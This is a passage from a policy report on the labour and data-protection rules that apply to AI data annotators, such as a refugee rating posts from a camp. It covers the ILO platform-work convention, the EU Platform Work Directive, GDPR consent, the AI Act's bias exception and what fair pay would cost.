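Countries must prevent abuses of migrants and refugees during recruitment and work, and give them "adequate protection". This provision is the closest to the woman's situation, but it doesn't define abuse or adequate protection. It would probably cover an agency that threatened to report her to the police if she quit, but it's much less clear whether it would cover an offer of $6 an hour for work worth $30.

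### What data workers asked for

Before the vote, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues recommended five changes to the draft convention. They made these recommendations for the Data Workers' Inquiry in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* (2026). The final text contains parts of some of them.

| Recommendation | Final text |
|---|---|
| Mention mental health explicitly | Countries must prevent diseases and injuries linked to the work; no mention of mental health |
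| Limit confidentiality agreements that stop workers talking or organising | Freedom of association; no limit on the agreements |
| Count training, waiting and preparation as paid time | Pay is for "the work performed", which the text doesn't define |
| Widen human review of rejected tasks, including partly finished ones | Review when an automated decision withholds money due; nothing specific on unfinished tasks |
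| Let workers take their work history to another platform | Support for skills, and a right to request one's own data; no transferable history |

The omission of mental health may matter least, because a government could reasonably treat depression and post-traumatic stress as occupational diseases under the general wording. But it could also limit its rules to physical injuries, which an explicit mention of mental health would have made harder.

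The gap on unpaid time costs workers money directly. Even if waiting for posts cut the woman's effective wage from $6 an hour to $4, the vendor would have paid everything it owed under the contract. She would have little basis for a complaint under the Convention unless national law counts waiting as work.

Both workers and vendors could use the final text in disputes over confidentiality. Workers could argue that freedom of association means little if they can't describe their jobs to a union. Vendors could cite another clause, which requires countries to protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information", and might claim that this covers even a client's name. But a right to a safe workplace is hard to use if workers can't tell anyone about their conditions. GIZ (2026), a report from the German government's development agency, finds that confidentiality agreements routinely prevent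 data workers from reporting harms or seeking redress. The report draws on existing research and consultations in Asia and Africa, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

### When the Convention could take effect

The Convention will come into force 12 months after the ILO registers ratifications by two countries, and it will bind only the countries that ratify it. Since the vote was in June 2026, it can't bind anyone before June 2027. Any country that ratifies it later will be bound after 12 months.

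If the United States ratified the Convention but the camp's host country didn't, the woman would probably gain little, even if an American developer used her ratings. Each government applies the Convention to platforms and intermediaries that operate in its territory and to people who work there. Under the Convention, the law of the place where the work happens should "preferably" govern a worker's terms. This would stop a vendor from choosing the country with the weakest rules, but "preferably" allows exceptions.

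### The European deadline that most countries missed

European Union law on platform work is only slightly further along. The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A directive sets goals that national laws must meet, so a private vendor generally has no new duties until its country passes such a law.

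The directive's main device is a rebuttable presumption of employment, as Parekh and Bell call it in *EU Platform Work Directive*. If the facts suggest that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law treats that person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. An annotator no longer has to prove that she is an employee against a company that holds all the records. Since a minimum wage, sick pay and paid leave often depend on being an employee, the presumption could raise her pay more than a rule about pay would.

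Workers managed by automated systems also get the right to information about those systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must also declare work in the country where people do it, which should help inspectors find cross-border work.

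Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. A vendor therefore couldn't use software to detect distress in an annotator's typing and give the work to somebody tougher, but it also couldn't use that software to offer her a break. She would have to tell someone that she was struggling, which is safe only if she doesn't lose work as a result.

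The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to infer workers' ethnic origin, religion or migration status. A vendor that wanted more refugee annotators would have to ask people about their background instead of guessing it from their names or messages.

About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. By their count, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had the necessary laws the day before the deadline. Haász's later list adds Lithuania, bringing the total to four of 27 member states, which matches the number Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

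The count understates progress in the rest of Europe. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status; Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive; and about ten countries had finished consultations or published plans. Stawiska also reports that unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections.

The directive covers only work done inside the EU. A refugee who rates posts for a platform from a reception centre near Rome could rely on the new Italian law, but the woman in the camp could not, even if the same platform hired her for the same project.

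### Why an employer's consent form carries little weight

To correct a group's underrepresentation, a vendor has to know who belongs to that group. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This restriction doesn't cover age, gender, income or education, so a developer can balance its annotators by those characteristics much more easily.

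One exception is the person's explicit consent to let somebody record and use a particular fact about her. This is separate from her agreement to do the work, which the contract covers. Under the GDPR, she must give this consent freely and be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it.

European regulators doubt that workers' consent can usually meet this standard. An employee asked to sign a consent form may fear that refusing will count against her, even if nobody has threatened her. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, therefore advises employers not to rely on consent for most uses of workers' data. It allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences. For example, if a film crew wants to record part of an office, employees can freely consent as long as anyone who objects gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends.

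The Platform Work Directive extends this reasoning to platform workers, including the self-employed. Its preamble states that they often have no real choice about how platforms use their data, and that platforms shouldn't rely on their consent.

Under the GDPR, an imbalance of power can be enough to make consent doubtful, even without the threat that the standard philosophical account of coercion requires.

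Targeted recruitment makes the problem worse, because belonging to the group is a condition of the job. If a vendor hires only members of one ethnic minority, a woman has to state her ethnicity to get the job, so her consent to disclose it can hardly count as free.

A vendor could avoid much of this by recruiting for language skills, which it can test without asking about ethnicity. After people start work, an independent body could invite them to describe their background in a voluntary survey and give the vendor only group totals. Nobody would lose work by leaving the survey blank. But people with the most to fear might not answer, and they could be the people the developer most needs to count. In a very small language community, even a language test may reveal someone's ethnicity.

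### Sensitive data without consent

The EU has another rule that was written with biased AI in mind. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of "high-risk" AI systems use sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The legislators justified this as a matter of substantial public interest, so the developer doesn't need the person's consent. It has to follow strict conditions instead:

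- It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- It must protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes, and limit who can see them.
- It may not pass the data to other parties.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if their retention period ends.
- It must record why it needed them.

The duty to try other data first resembles the search for alternatives to recruiting people. A developer that could detect the bias with simulated annotators would not be allowed to collect real people's ethnicity to do so. But simulated annotators are least reliable for small and unusual groups, so the developer's case for using real data would be strongest when the missing group is hardest to simulate.

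The ban on passing data to others is awkward for the industry because vendors usually know the annotators, but developers usually analyse the labels. A vendor that recorded an annotator's ethnicity and sent it to the developer could break the ban. The vendor might have to do the analysis itself and report only the results.

The rule also covers few of the systems that use alignment data, because it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess claims for public benefits. General-purpose chatbots and tools that moderate hateful posts aren't automatically high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and models. This would make it easier to measure who is missing from the data, but it would do so by removing the need to ask for their consent.

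EU law can therefore protect the woman's data better than her work. If a vendor based in Berlin hired her, the GDPR would generally protect what she told the vendor about her ethnicity, because the regulation covers companies established in the EU wherever their workers live. But the Platform Work Directive would do nothing for her wage.

### Rules that rarely meet

Developers, governments and researchers have mostly dealt with consent, pay and representation separately.

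| Measure | Consent | Pay | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vendor terms | Wellbeing standards | Promise of fair pay, with no figure | Not part of the promise |
| Partnership on AI guidelines | Clear instructions and a channel for questions | Local living wage | Workers suited to the task |
| Transparency Index | Disclosure of protections | Disclosure of pay | Countries with a quarter of the workers |
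| Convention 193 | Leaving serious danger; explanations and reviews | Minimum wage for employees | Ban on discrimination |
| Platform Work Directive | Human review; limits on monitoring | Easier access to employee status | Ban on inferring ethnicity |
| GDPR | Free consent to the use of sensitive data | None | Limits on recording group membership |
| AI Act | Safeguards in place of consent | None | Correction of bias in high-risk systems |

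None of these measures requires a developer to include a missing group, pay its members fairly and let them refuse without a penalty. The Transparency Index comes closest to covering all three, but it covers only whether companies disclose what they do. Convention 193 has the broadest protections for workers. Its ban on discrimination could help a refugee whom a platform rejected because of her origin, but it wouldn't oblige a developer to look for her. American rules for medical research come closer, because researchers with federal funding must include minorities and obtain voluntary consent, but the Common Rule mostly doesn't apply to private developers.

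A developer could combine all three in its contract with the vendor without waiting for a new law. The contract could set the number of annotators from the missing group, their hourly rate, and what happens when someone stops early. It could also give the annotators the right to enforce those terms and let an outside researcher interview them.

The extra wages would be modest. For 97 people working five hours each, raising the hourly rate from $6 to $16 would cost $4,850. If 20 of them stopped halfway and the vendor still paid them for all five hours, hiring others to finish their work would cost another $800. Interviews, translation and legal advice could easily cost more, but most of those costs don't grow with the hours of annotation, so they would take up a larger share of a small project's budget.
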